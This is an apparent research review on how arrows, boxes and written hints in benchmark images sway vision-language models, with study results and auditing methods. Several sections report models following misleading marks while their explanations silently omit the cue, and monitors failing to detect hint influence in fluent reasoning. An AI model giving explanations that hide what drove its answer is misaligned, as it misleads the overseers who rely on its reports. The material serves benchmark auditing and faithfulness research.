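Arrows had no clear benefit in a small medical study. In *An Exploratory Study*, Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues (2026) showed four chatbots 16 urological images, including X-rays and ultrasound scans, in May 2025, then showed them again with a red arrow pointing to the main finding. One of the researchers scored the interpretations from 1 to 5. Gemini refused to interpret any of the images, and Copilot refused four.

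On the 12 images that the other three chatbots all interpreted, the median score with the arrow rose from 4 to 5 for ChatGPT and from 2 to 3.5 for Copilot, but fell from 4 to 3.5 for Grok. None of these changes was statistically significant. Across all the images each chatbot interpreted, ChatGPT did better with the arrow on five and worse on three, while Grok did better on six and worse on seven.

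The prompt also changed between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the arrow. Without the arrow, the prompt asked for a description of the findings in the image; with it, the prompt asked only what the arrow indicated. Since the top score required a complete description, the narrower question may have lowered some scores. The arrow version always came second, and the person scoring the answers knew which version each came from. Yudovich and colleagues say that, with so few images, they can't rule out an effect large enough to matter clinically.

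## What happens when a mark singles out one answer, and does the model say so?

Marking one answer option per question can determine most of a model's answers. In tests by Rahimiakbar and colleagues, an open model got 91% of questions right when the marks were on the right options, 50% with no marks, and 4% when the marks were on wrong options. Its explanations rarely mentioned the marks. Few other results are this extreme. Some models followed marks much less, and this model followed them less in photographs than in simple drawings.

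### Questions with an option already filled in

In an early experiment, Lim and Lee (2024, *Measuring Agreeableness Bias in Multimodal Models*) turned multiple-choice questions from two text benchmarks into images that showed each question with all its options. MMLU tests general knowledge and mathematics and has four options per question. Social IQa is about appropriate responses in social situations and has three. Each model saw the plain images, then versions with option A marked on every question, then versions with option B marked, and so on.

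On the MMLU pictures, Lim and Lee filled in the bubble next to one option and coloured its text, as if someone had already answered. In another version they only doubled the option's font size. On the Social IQa pictures, they either filled in the bubble and highlighted the text in yellow, or used a light blue highlight on a page that looked like a website.

The table gives the models' accuracy on the MMLU pictures.

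| Model | No mark | A marked | B marked | C marked | D marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.02% | 56.99% | 62.25% | 49.84% | 51.73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.08% | 67.19% | 63.65% | 62.92% | 73.62% |
| Claude Haiku | 64.0% | 64.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.2% | 50.2% | 48.3% | 52.1% | 49.3% |

These scores understate how often the marks changed an answer, because the marked option was sometimes the right one. How often a model chose the marked option is more informative. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose C on 27.75% of the plain questions and 72.73% of the questions with C marked, and its accuracy fell by 23 points. Marking any of the other three options raised the rate at which it chose that option by 30 to 36 points. The rises were 11 to 24 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4 to 21 for Claude Haiku. If the marks had always been on the right options, the same tendency would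 have raised all three models' scores.

LLaVA-1.5 hardly reacted to the marks, but this doesn't mean it had better judgment. It got only half the questions right to begin with, and the marks mostly raised the probability it gave to option D, whichever option they were on. It may have failed to perceive the marks or to connect them with the options. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, gave an option a higher probability even when the only change was a larger font.

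The style of the mark mattered more for Claude Haiku than for Gemini 1.5 Flash. On the website-style Social IQa pictures, marking an option made Claude Haiku choose it 6 to 15 percentage points more often. With the filled bubble and yellow highlight, the increase was 42 to 65 points. When C had the yellow highlight, Claude Haiku chose C on every question, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 44%, which must be the share of questions whose right answer was C. Gemini 1.5 Flash followed both styles about equally, with increases of 22 to 43 points.

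The two styles differed in layout as well as colour, so it isn't clear what Claude Haiku was reacting to. But testing it only with the blue highlight would have suggested that leaving marks in the images was fairly safe. All four models are now old, so the exact numbers matter less than this sensitivity to format.

### A thicker box

The marks in those pictures were on written options, but Balasubramanian and colleagues tested marks on objects in photographs. They used 100 of the CV-Bench questions about which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera. The correct answer was A as often as B, and on the left as often as on the right. They made two versions of each question, one with a cue favouring the correct answer and one with a cue favouring the wrong one.

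They tried three cues in the image and three similar ones in the text:

| Cue in the image | Counterpart in the text |
|---|---|
| A hint about the answer, written on the image | A hint after the question, such as "According to me, the answer is (A)" |
| A thicker line for one object's box | Asterisks around one option's letter |
| Swapping the objects' left and right positions | Swapping the order of the options |

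The written hint and the thicker box are endorsing marks. Position, which isn't a mark, shows whether a model tends to choose the object on one side.

Their measure of a cue's effect is the *accuracy gap*: accuracy when the cue favours the truth minus accuracy when it opposes it. Some algebra helps in interpreting this number. Suppose that a model follows the cue on a share f of the questions and answers the rest as it would without the cue, with accuracy a. Then:

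accuracy with the cue on the right answer = f + (1 − f)a

accuracy with the cue on a wrong answer = (1 − f)a

accuracy gap = f

The gap between accuracy with helpful cues and accuracy with misleading ones therefore estimates how often the cue decides the answer. Inflation is accuracy with helpful cues minus a, the accuracy on clean images. It equals f(1 − a), which is smaller than the gap because the model would have got some of those questions right anyway. For example, a model that gets 70% right on clean images and follows the cue 30% of the time would score 79% with helpful cues and 49% with misleading ones. The gap is 30 points, but the helpful cues inflate the score by only 9. A benchmark designer who saw only the 9-point rise might think the marks hardly mattered.

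The calculation assumes that the model follows helpful and misleading cues equally often, and as often on easy questions as on hard ones. The model might well rely on cues mostly when its confidence is low. In that case, helpful cues would inflate its score by more than f(1 − a).

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested 12 models. Six were ordinary VLMs from the Llama, Qwen and InternVL families. Two, LLaVA-CoT and VLM-R1, were described as learning to reason step by step from worked examples. The other four (QVQ, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini) were reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. These four generally had smaller accuracy gaps than the rest.

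The researchers also tested the models with 25 solved examples before the question. In some versions, the cue pointed to the right answer in every example, which could teach a model to trust it. These biased examples widened the gaps for models trained by reinforcement learning, but not for the others. For all kinds of models, some gaps were large even with unbiased examples or none. So a model can follow a benchmark's marks without first learning from the benchmark that they are reliable.

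### Did the explanations mention the cue?

The models wrote out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. Balasubramanian and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.1, to sort these explanations into three groups. An explanation "relied" on the cue if it gave the cue as at least part of the reason for the answer. It "discarded" the cue if it mentioned it but would have reached the same answer without it. Otherwise the cue was "unmentioned".

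The calculation of how often a model admitted relying on a cue included only questions that the model got right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one. It excluded cues whose overall effect on that model was not statistically significant. This design is sensible because the two versions of each question differed only in the cue, so an explanation that didn't mention the cue most likely left out something that affected the answer.

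The eight models without reinforcement learning almost never mentioned relying on a cue, even when the accuracy gap was large. The four with it did so more often, mainly for cues in the text and for explicit hints. But no model mentioned box thickness or position at a significant rate, and biased examples did not make the models mention cues more often.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that a model mentions a cue if relying on it would sound reasonable. "The hint says A" is a reason to answer A, but a thicker line is not a reason to think a desk is close to the camera. They find some support for this in two image collections with built-in biases. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background is usually a good clue. In CelebA, the task is to say whether a celebrity has blond hair, and more of the blond people in the collection are women than men.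 The table compares accuracy on images that fit these patterns with accuracy on images that break them, such as a water bird on land.

| Model | Birds: fits / breaks pattern | Cites background | Hair: fits / breaks pattern | Cites gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2V 11B | 97% / 49% | 41% | 94% / 88% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% / 64% | 76% | 91% / 88% | 0% |
| QVQ-72B | 96% / 62% | 88% | 93% / 85% | 1% |
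| o4-mini | 96% / 85% | 87% | 93% / 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% / 90% | 70% | 92% / 87% | 0% |

The models' explanations often gave the background as a reason but almost never gave gender as one, even though many mentioned the person's gender in passing. This fits the hypothesis, but the comparison is imperfect because gender affected accuracy less than the background did for most of these models, so there was less reliance on gender to report.

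A simpler possibility is that a thicker box makes one object more noticeable without the model representing the thickness as something it could report. The experiment can't distinguish this from a model omitting the reason because it sounds silly, and Balasubramanian and colleagues say they have no theory of why some cues are mentioned more than others. Their access to two companies' models was also incomplete, because OpenAI provided only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning and they had to prompt the Gemini models to write out their reasoning as part of the answer.

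This matters for leaks because some marks in real benchmarks are just as subtle. Wang and colleagues list arrows, circles, and brightness or contrast edits that make the target region stand out among the answer hints in medical images. If the results for thick boxes carry over to these edits, a model's explanation is unlikely to mention them.

Some explanations showed the problem in another way, by contradicting the model's answer. In one example, a model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, and then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this *inconsistent reasoning*, and found it more often when the cue pointed to a wrong answer. In principle, it could reveal a cue's influence even when the explanation doesn't mention the cue. But it was less common with image cues, where such a sign is most needed, than with text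 cues.

### Marks on coloured polygons

Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested clean images alongside images with helpful or misleading marks, which allows a comparison between marked and unmarked images that the accuracy gap doesn't provide. They also checked the explanations. Their main test used pictures of coloured polygons. In one example, the question was about the colour of the eight-sided polygon, which was purple. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly on the clean image. With marks that favoured the option "red", it described the polygon as red and didn't mention the marks, although the polygon was still purple and in plain view.

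The same model's results on 100 such pictures were:

| Cues | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Helpful marks | 91 |
| Misleading marks | 4 |
| Helpful marks and a helpful text hint | 96 |
| Misleading marks and a misleading text hint | 2 |

With five options, random guessing would get about 20 right. The model got only four right, so the misleading marks moved its answers to a particular wrong option rather than just distracting it.

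The accuracy gap is 91 − 4 = 87 points, so by the formula above, the marks determined about 87% of the answers. In the researchers' direct count, the model chose the misleadingly marked option on 44 (88%) of the 50 pictures it had solved without marks. Helpful marks raised accuracy by 41 points, close to the 43.5 that the formula predicts for a model with 50% accuracy without marks.

A *targeted error* is a wrong answer that matches the option a misleading mark singled out. The error is *silent* if the model's explanation doesn't acknowledge the cue. *Acknowledgment* means any explicit mention of the mark or hint, even one that rejects it. Naming the marked object or repeating the suggested answer doesn't count. A language model labelled the responses, and two people checked a sample of 100. Its labels matched their final verdicts in 54 of 55 cases for image cues and all 58 for text cues.

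Of the 44 targeted errors, 40 were silent. Three of the six answers that resisted the mark mentioned it.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues then added a text hint favouring the same wrong option. Targeted errors rose from 44 to 49 out of 50, but silent ones fell from 40 to 6. Someone who looked only at the explanations might think the model had become more trustworthy, even though it was wrong more often.

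Most of the increase in acknowledgment came from mentions of the text hint. Of the 49 explanations for targeted errors, 35 mentioned only the text hint, 3 only the marks, 5 both and 6 neither. The marks came up in 8 of 49 explanations, compared with 4 of 44 before. An auditor who counted mentions of any hint as a single category would miss that the explanations still rarely mentioned the marks.

### Other images and other models

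The researchers repeated the comparison with three more open models and with recoloured photographs from COCO, a large image collection. The table includes only images that a model had solved without cues, so the number of images varies. "Followed" means the model chose the wrong option that the cues favoured, and "silent" means its explanation did not mention any cue.

| Images | Model | Number | Marks only: followed (silent) | Marks and text: followed (silent) |
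|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 (40) | 49 (6) |
| Polygons | Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 (2) | 24 (0) |
| Polygons | InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 (4) | 33 (0) |
| Polygons | Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 (7) | 16 (11) |
| Photographs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 (19) | 57 (49 or 50) |
| Photographs | Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 (0) | 8 (2) |
| Photographs | InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 (12) | 27 (14) |
| Photographs | Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 (7) | 24 (23) |

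The "marks only" column is the most relevant to leaking marks. Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the four, followed the marks least. All four models followed them less in photographs than in polygon pictures, perhaps because naming the colour of an everyday object is easier than finding the eight-sided polygon.

How often the explanations mentioned the marks varied just as much. InternVL3.5-8B mentioned them in 27 of the 31 polygon answers that followed the marks, but in none of the 12 such answers for photographs. Across all four models, only one of the 39 photograph answers that followed the marks came with an explanation that mentioned them. A model that mentions marks in simple test pictures can therefore fail to mention them in photographs, which are closer to what most benchmarks contain.

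In photographs, however, adding the text hint raised both targeted errors and silent ones for all four models. The result in which targeted errors rose from 44 to 49 while silent ones fell from 40 to 6 is therefore a counterexample to the idea that fewer silent errors mean a more robust model, rather than a general pattern, and Rahimiakbar and colleagues present it as a counterexample. They chose this comparison as their main one only after the fact, and the rise from 44 to 49 is no longer clearly distinguishable from chance once one accounts for all the comparisons they made.

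They also ran smaller tests on three commercial models, including questions from BLINK about artistic style and visual similarity. The cues were always misleading.

| Questions | Model | Solved without cues | Followed the cues | Of these, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | GPT-6 Luna | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographs | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49 | 2 | 0 |
| Polygons | GPT-6 Luna | 34 | 12 | 6 |
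| Polygons | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | 15 | 2 |
| Polygons | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| BLINK | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21 | 19 | 4 |
| BLINK | GPT-6 Luna | 22 | 19 | 19 |

GPT-6 Luna followed none of the cues in photographs but 19 out of 22 in BLINK, and it never mentioned them. The type of question evidently matters a lot. Judging which of two paintings is closer in style to a third leaves more room for doubt than naming a colour, so a hint may have more influence. The BLINK questions also had only two options, so every valid wrong answer counted as following the cue.

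All these runs combined marks in the image with a text hint, so they don't isolate the effect of the marks. The text hint could be responsible for most of the combined effect. Among the open models, adding text raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's targeted errors in photographs from 19 to 57. The commercial results show that a newer model can still follow an endorsement of a wrong answer without mentioning it, but they don't show how it would respond to a leftover red circle. The procedures also differed between runs, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

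### Hints written in the image

The open models in those tests had 4 billion to 9 billion parameters. For larger models, the closest evidence from 2026 is about written hints, which are more explicit than boxes or circles. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested two ordinary VLMs and two reasoning models from the Qwen family, with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used mathematics problems written entirely inside an image.

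They then added a hint in favour of a wrong option. One hint was that a Stanford professor had given that answer, another was that the user thought it was right, and a third was that a bribed member of staff had revealed it. A fourth, much less direct hint described a line of computer output in which a "reward estimate" equalled the option's letter. Each model answered every problem ten times with the hint and ten times without it, and the researchers kept only the problems that the model usually solved without the hint. They measured how much more often it chose the hinted option when the hint was there.

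All the hints except the computer output consistently drew the models towards the wrong option, and the professor had more influence than the user. Most hints had about the same effect whether the text was in the prompt or written in the image. The computer output, however, had little effect in the prompt but a measurable one in the image. A second hint of similar subtlety gave the same result for one of the 32-billion-parameter models, while a more explicit one worked in both places. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues conclude that subtle hints may be more influential in an image. This has not yet been tested with boxes and arrows, but if it holds for them too, it is a problem for benchmarks, where leftover marks rarely come with an explicit claim about the answer.

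The researchers also had a separate model read the explanations to see whether it could detect the hint's influence. In one version, they told this monitor that there might have been a hint and asked whether the hint had affected the reasoning. In the other, they asked only whether the answer relied mainly on text or on the image. The whole problem was in the image, so reliance on text would have revealed the hint's influence.

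When told to look for a hint, the monitor did fairly well with the reasoning models because their explanations tended to mention it. Otherwise, it did worse with these models because their long, fluent explanations made the hint look like part of an analysis of the image. The pattern reversed with the ordinary VLMs. Their explanations mentioned the hint less, but they were short and often contradicted the image, which the monitor could detect without being told about the hint. A smaller check with GPT-5.4-mini as the monitor gave similar scores, so weakness in the original monitor doesn't fully explain the difficulty.

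A benchmark auditor is usually in the position of the uninformed monitor, because nobody has told them which marks might be influencing the answers. The reasoning models that now dominate most leaderboards may therefore be harder to audit from their explanations, even though they mention hints more often.

### What explanations can reveal

If an explanation mentions an arrow that the question doesn't refer to, the model has almost certainly detected it, and the image is worth checking. Searching explanations for words such as "circled" or "highlighted" takes little effort and can find images whose marks may give away the answer. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the marks are harmless, because the explanations for 38 of the 39 answers that followed marks in photographs didn't mention the mark.

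Mentioning a mark also doesn't show that the model resisted it. In 11 of 12 comparisons by Rahimiakbar and colleagues, answers that acknowledged a cue were more likely to have followed it than answers that did not. This association is shaky, since leaving out a single model reverses its direction in half of the comparisons. It doesn't mean that mentioning a cue makes a model follow it, but it gives no support to the idea that a model which notices a mark will resist it.

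Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested a prompt that asked the models to describe the visual evidence first and to acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon pictures with misleading marks and text, the prompt reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent errors from six to none, but the model made 39 targeted errors with or without it. On 65 photographs, the model's targeted errors rose from 54 to 62 with the prompt, and its silent errors rose from about 46 to 60. Across 12 combinations of models and tasks, targeted errors increased in seven, decreased in three and stayed the same in two.

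In a test with text hints only, the researchers told the model that the suggestion came from an earlier annotator who might be wrong. Silent errors on 49 polygon pictures fell from 39 to 5, but targeted errors stayed at 43.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, from tests on small text-only models, that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The hint may change the reasoning itself, for example by making the model look for arguments for one option, and that reasoning may then lead to the answer. A red box could similarly lead a model to examine one object more closely and describe it accurately without mentioning the box. The explanation would be true of the later steps but wouldn't help anyone find the leak.

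Some evidence suggests that the reasoning often matters less than it appears to. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the answer options while 18 VLMs wrote explanations for questions without added hints. The models often favoured their final answer before they started writing or within the first few steps, and the rest of the explanation tended to strengthen that preference. Reasoning models corrected their early mistakes more often than ordinary ones.

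Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested the role of the explanation more directly, using 50 photographs with misleading marks and text. They replaced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's explanation with different texts and had the model choose an answer immediately afterwards.

| Text supplied | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Its explanation from the image with misleading cues | 3 |
| Its explanation from the clean image | 30 |
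| Only its answer from the clean image | 38 |
| Its explanation from the clean image, with the answer removed | 1 |

The rise from 3 to 30 is weak evidence that good visual reasoning can overcome a misleading mark, because the bare answer worked even better and the reasoning without the answer was nearly useless. The model adopted the supplied answer all 50 times, including the 12 times it was wrong. It seems to have treated the clean explanation largely as one more hint. However, the explanation was mostly general strategy once the answer was removed, so a detailed description of the objects might have done better.

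## How can leakage be detected?

The most reliable way to detect a leaking mark is to change the image and see whether a model's answers change. An auditor can remove the mark, move it, or leave it in place and hide the evidence it points to. Screening the images for marks first takes less work, but it only finds candidates for these tests.

### Screening the images

Drawing software leaves patterns that are uncommon in photographs, such as a line of constant thickness in one exact shade of red. A simple program can search for them. A search for red lines will also flag some stop signs and miss white arrows on X-rays, so the program's rules have to suit the kind of image. Rare marks are hard to find even with a trained classifier, as Shtedritski and colleagues learned when they searched part of CLIP's training data.

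A VLM can also do the screening. Wang and colleagues used two on their medical questions. GPT-5.4-mini picked out 2,605 candidates in a broad first pass. The stronger GPT-5.4 then filtered out measuring calipers, original diagrams, software overlays, parts of graphs and text that gave no hint, which left 1,088 manual annotations. It classified 856 of these as unnecessary to the question and as pointing directly to a finding relevant to the answer.

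Text on an image is easier to screen because a program can compare it with the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found visible text in the images of 4,122 questions. The text overlapped with the correct answer in 172 of them, and GPT-5.4 classified it as revealing or strongly suggesting the answer in 65.

Someone should then check by hand whether each mark bears on the answer. They should check whether the question mentions the mark, whether the question would still make sense if the mark were removed, and whether the mark falls on the evidence or on only one of the options. Without this check, screening would also flag BLINK's harmless referring marks.

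A positive screening result means that a person or model rated the mark as potentially helpful, but it doesn't show that the mark changed any answers. Screening can also miss leaks, because a judging model may fail to detect a mark that another model uses.

### Removing the mark

An auditor can check whether a mark affects accuracy by testing the same model on the same questions with and without the mark. This is easy if the unmarked original image still exists. Otherwise, an editing program has to erase the mark and fill the gap with plausible background, which is called *inpainting*.

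Wang and colleagues did this for 200 medical questions. They located each mark, edited only a crop around it and put the crop back, so that the rest of the image stayed the same. They kept an edit only if it removed the whole mark, preserved the medical content, added nothing odd and left the question and answer valid. Of 370 images sampled, 200 passed. These criteria are sensible, but they limit the test to marks that are easy to erase. An arrow whose tip touches a tiny fracture may be unusually helpful and unusually hard to remove.

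If accuracy falls when the marks are removed, the size of the drop is an estimate of the inflation. This test doesn't work for referring marks, because the question makes no sense without them. Marks may also leak answers even when accuracy doesn't fall, since a model that gets nearly everything right without them has little room to improve, but the same marks could still raise a weaker model's score.

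### Is the difference more than chance?

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 100 questions, each with a marked and a clean image, and gets these results:

| | Right on clean image | Wrong on clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Right on marked image | 52 | 18 |
| Wrong on marked image | 4 | 26 |

Accuracy is 70% with the marks and 56% without them, so the estimated inflation is 14 points. The model's result changed on 22 questions. If the marks had no effect, each of these changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 11 would go each way. *McNemar's test* measures how far the actual split is from even:

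(18 − 4)² / (18 + 4) = 196 / 22 ≈ 8.9

A statistic of 8.9 gives a p-value of about 0.003, which means that if the marks made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. The formula is an approximation, and calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly gives 0.004.

The 78 questions with the same result both times don't affect the test, but they do affect the inflation estimate, which is (18 − 4) / 100, or 14 percentage points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the inflation runs from 5 to 23 points. The auditor can therefore be fairly sure that the marks raise the score, but can't tell precisely by how much.

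Using the same questions for both versions makes the test much more sensitive. If the 70% and the 56% came from two separate groups of 100 questions, the p-value would be about 0.04, because one group might have been easier.

The four questions that the model got right only without the mark are important to the calculation. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, used McNemar's test to compare results on the same 400 medical questions, including a comparison between real images and versions cut into small squares and shuffled. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 56.5% right with the real images and 43.8% with the shuffled ones. It also got 14% of the questions right *only* with the shuffled image, which is hard to explain except by guessing or unstable answers. Leaving those questions out of the calculation would have made the real images look about twice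 as helpful as they were.

A large p-value doesn't show that marks are harmless. If the model had answered nine questions correctly only with the marked images and five only with the clean ones, the statistic would be 1.1 and the p-value about 0.29. The estimated inflation would still be 4 points, which could change the order of models on a leaderboard, but 100 questions are too few to distinguish it from chance.

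Models can also give different answers to the same input. These random changes tend to go from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right, so they mainly make small effects harder to detect. Wang and colleagues ran each model ten times on each version of an image to reduce this problem. An auditor can also run the same marked images twice and count how many answers change. Repeated runs don't add independent questions, though, so entering ten runs of 100 questions in McNemar's test as 1,000 questions would make the result look far too certain. Treating several questions about one image as independent causes the same problem to a lesser extent.

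Random variation creates a bias if the auditor retests only the questions that the model got right with the mark. Suppose that a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, with or without the mark. On the selected questions, its accuracy would fall from 100% to about 80% when the auditor removed the marks. This apparent inflation of 20 points would come entirely from the selection.

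### Moving the mark

An auditor can remove a mark to test whether it helps the model, or move it to test whether the model's answer depends on where it is. In the pharmacy example, the auditor would move the red box from the pharmacy's sign to the bakery's. If the model's answer changes to the bakery, the box's position must have caused the change, because both versions of the image contain the same box.

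The auditor also needs to know how often the model chooses the bakery on clean images, since it would sometimes do so by guessing. If the model chooses the newly marked option on 10 of 100 clean images and on 45 of the same images with the moved box, the box accounts for about 35 of the 45 choices. McNemar's test works here too, with "chose the marked option" in place of "answered correctly".

Moving the box to an irrelevant place, such as an empty patch of sky, shows how much the mere presence of a box affects accuracy. If accuracy is 64% with no box, 64% with the box in the sky, and 90% with the box on the correct sign, the box's position explains the whole 26-point gain. If accuracy is lower with the box in the sky than with no box, the box is probably distracting the model.

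Comparing accuracy with marks on right and wrong answers, without also testing clean images, gives only the accuracy gap of Balasubramanian and colleagues, which is larger than the inflation. Tests that move a mark can also underestimate its influence, because a model might ignore a box on an obviously wrong option but follow one on a plausible option when it is uncertain.

This test does not work for referring marks. When the question is "What is in the red box?", moving the box to another sign changes the right answer, so a model that follows the box is answering the question as intended.

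### Hiding the evidence

In the most demanding test, the auditor keeps the mark but hides the evidence inside it. If the model still answers correctly, its answer didn't come from that evidence. In the pharmacy example, the auditor would cover the writing on all four signs and leave the box around one. Covering only the boxed sign would be a mistake, because the patch would also single out the right option.

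Accuracy can stay high for reasons unrelated to the mark, so the auditor also needs images with the evidence hidden and no mark. The invented numbers below illustrate the expected results for the two street-sign examples, with four options per question. The phone-number column uses the earlier search figures. The pharmacy column is based on a hypothetical model that picks the boxed option 80% of the time and otherwise answers as it would without a box.

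| Box | Evidence | Phone number | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Visible | 64% | 60% |
| On the right sign | Visible | 90% | 92% |
| None | Hidden | 25% | 25% |
| On the right sign | Hidden | 25% | 85% |

The pharmacy box gives away the answer by itself, so accuracy stays at 85% with no writing to read. The phone-number box only shows the model where to look, so it stops helping when the number is hidden. High accuracy with the evidence hidden therefore strongly suggests an endorsing mark, provided that accuracy is low without the mark. Low accuracy doesn't rule out a locating mark, which can still inflate the ordinary score.

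Two studies from 2026 hid the evidence in images to test whether models rely on it, not whether they follow marks. They are useful here mainly because they show how many answers survive when the evidence is hidden and there is no mark.

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) used questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a certain object is in a photograph. They kept only questions whose right answer was "yes", so that there was an object to hide, and edited the photographs in three ways. BlackMask paints the object's pixels black, and BlackBox blacks out the whole rectangle around it. EntitySwap uses an image-editing model to replace the object with an unrelated one, so the right answer becomes "no". The table shows how often each model still answered "yes".

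| Model | Original | BlackMask | BlackBox | EntitySwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

The BlackMask results look worse than they are, because a glove-shaped black patch on a baseball player's hand still has the outline of a glove, and a person might reasonably answer "yes" too. BlackBox hides the outline but leaves the player and the field, and Lan and colleagues conclude that the surrounding scene alone may be enough to support an answer. EntitySwap is the fairest test of the three because it visibly replaces the object with something else, yet the models still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time.

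Even when much more of the image was hidden, with three-quarters of each photograph black, the models' accuracy on POPE's mix of "yes" and "no" questions was still 76% to 81%. It fell to between 50% and 57% only when they had no usable image. An auditor who hid the evidence, left an arrow in place and measured 75% accuracy could easily attribute to the arrow accuracy that came from the rest of the scene.

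A model can also become less sure of an answer without changing it. According to the supplement to *Seeing without Looking*, the average probability of "yes" fell from 93% on the original images to 77% with BlackMask and 61% with BlackBox. Comparing a model's probabilities, where they are available, can therefore reveal an influence that the final answers don't show.

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used inpainting instead of black patches to erase the lesion from 219 images, including X-rays, brain scans and colonoscopy pictures. They asked nine commercial models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, questions such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" The models were right on 82.9% to 88.8% of the images with a lesion, and still reported the finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of the images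 after the lesion was erased.

The wording of the question alone doesn't explain this, because none of the models reported a finding when they got a plain grey image instead. They also reported findings less often, on 9.0% to 30.9% of images, when the image had never contained a lesion.

Imperfect erasures are part of the explanation. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erased images without knowing which images had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. The nine models reported the finding in 64.6% of their answers on those 16 images, and in 43.3% of their answers on the 20 images where the specialists saw no finding. So some of the apparent mistakes were probably correct readings of what was left, but many were not. The 43.3% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 31.7% to 56.1%, and the researchers ran each model only once.

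Vague questions were another problem. On average, the models reported 26.9% of erased polyps when asked about polyps and 52.4% when asked about any abnormality, but a "yes" to the broader question could be correct because something else in the image was abnormal. An auditor who hides evidence should check that nothing else makes the same answer correct.

### Control edits

Editing an image to remove a mark or hide evidence can itself change a model's answers. To measure this, Gurram and colleagues made a *control edit* for each erasure. They used the same tool to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image, leaving the lesion intact. Their measure, the *evidence sensitivity gap*, is:

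share of erased images on which the model denied the lesion − share of control-edited images on which it denied the lesion

An answer of "absent" or a referral to someone else counted as a denial. A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of zero, and so does one that denies the lesion whenever it detects an edit. The nine commercial models had gaps of 0.269 to 0.470. MedScope-4B, a small model that the researchers trained on edited images, denied the lesion on 90.4% of erased images and 14.6% of control-edited ones, for a gap of 0.758.

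An auditor can estimate how much a model's accuracy depends on an arrow by testing it on the original images, on copies with the arrow erased, and on control copies that keep the arrow but have an arrow-shaped edit elsewhere. If accuracy is 80% on the originals, 77% on the control copies and 68% on the copies without arrows, about 3 points of the 12-point drop come from the editing and 9 from losing the arrow.

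Checking edits by eye isn't enough. The two specialists were poor at telling edited images from unedited ones, but a classifier that Gurram and colleagues trained to do this was much better. Given one control-edited and one unedited image, it would rate the edited one as more likely to be edited about 83% of the time. A VLM might respond to the same invisible traces as the classifier.

Unfamiliar-looking edits can have a large effect on a model's answers. The researchers trained one version of their model on images with lesions erased, but without any control edits, which leave the lesion visible. When they made control edits with a tool that was new to the model, this version wrongly answered that 43.2% of the visible lesions were absent. A version that had also trained on control edits made this error for 16.0%. The first version had apparently learned, at least in part, to treat an edit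 as a sign that there was no lesion.

Arrows usually end next to the evidence, so the control edit should also ideally be about as close to it as the arrow was. An edit farther away can't show the effect of a nearby one. Gurram and colleagues tested nearby edits by filling in a ring around intact lesions. With the unfamiliar tool, an early version of MedScope-4B answered that the lesion was absent in 20.3% of these cases, compared with 12.6% after an edit farther away.

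Marks are harder to remove cleanly when they cover evidence. A thick box can hide part of a number, and inpainting can't recover what was underneath, only fill the gap with something plausible. The "clean" copy then lacks some of the evidence as well as the mark, so the fall in accuracy overstates the mark's contribution. A control edit won't correct this, because it covers something unimportant. Recovering the hidden evidence requires the original, unmarked image.

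Where possible, it is better to draw the marks on clean images, which avoids inpainting. This matters because MedScope-4B had a large advantage on edited images over the model it was built from, but the advantage disappeared on unedited ones. On 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, one with a polyp and one without, both models had a gap of only 0.243.

### Why filters without images miss marks

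Benchmark designers often look for leaks by giving a model the questions without the images. *LIME* (Zhu, Zang and colleagues, 2024) condenses ten existing benchmarks into a smaller one and removes questions that text-only language models could answer. It defines two kinds of "answer leakage", one in which the text contains everything needed to answer the question and one in which the model has memorized the question from its training data.

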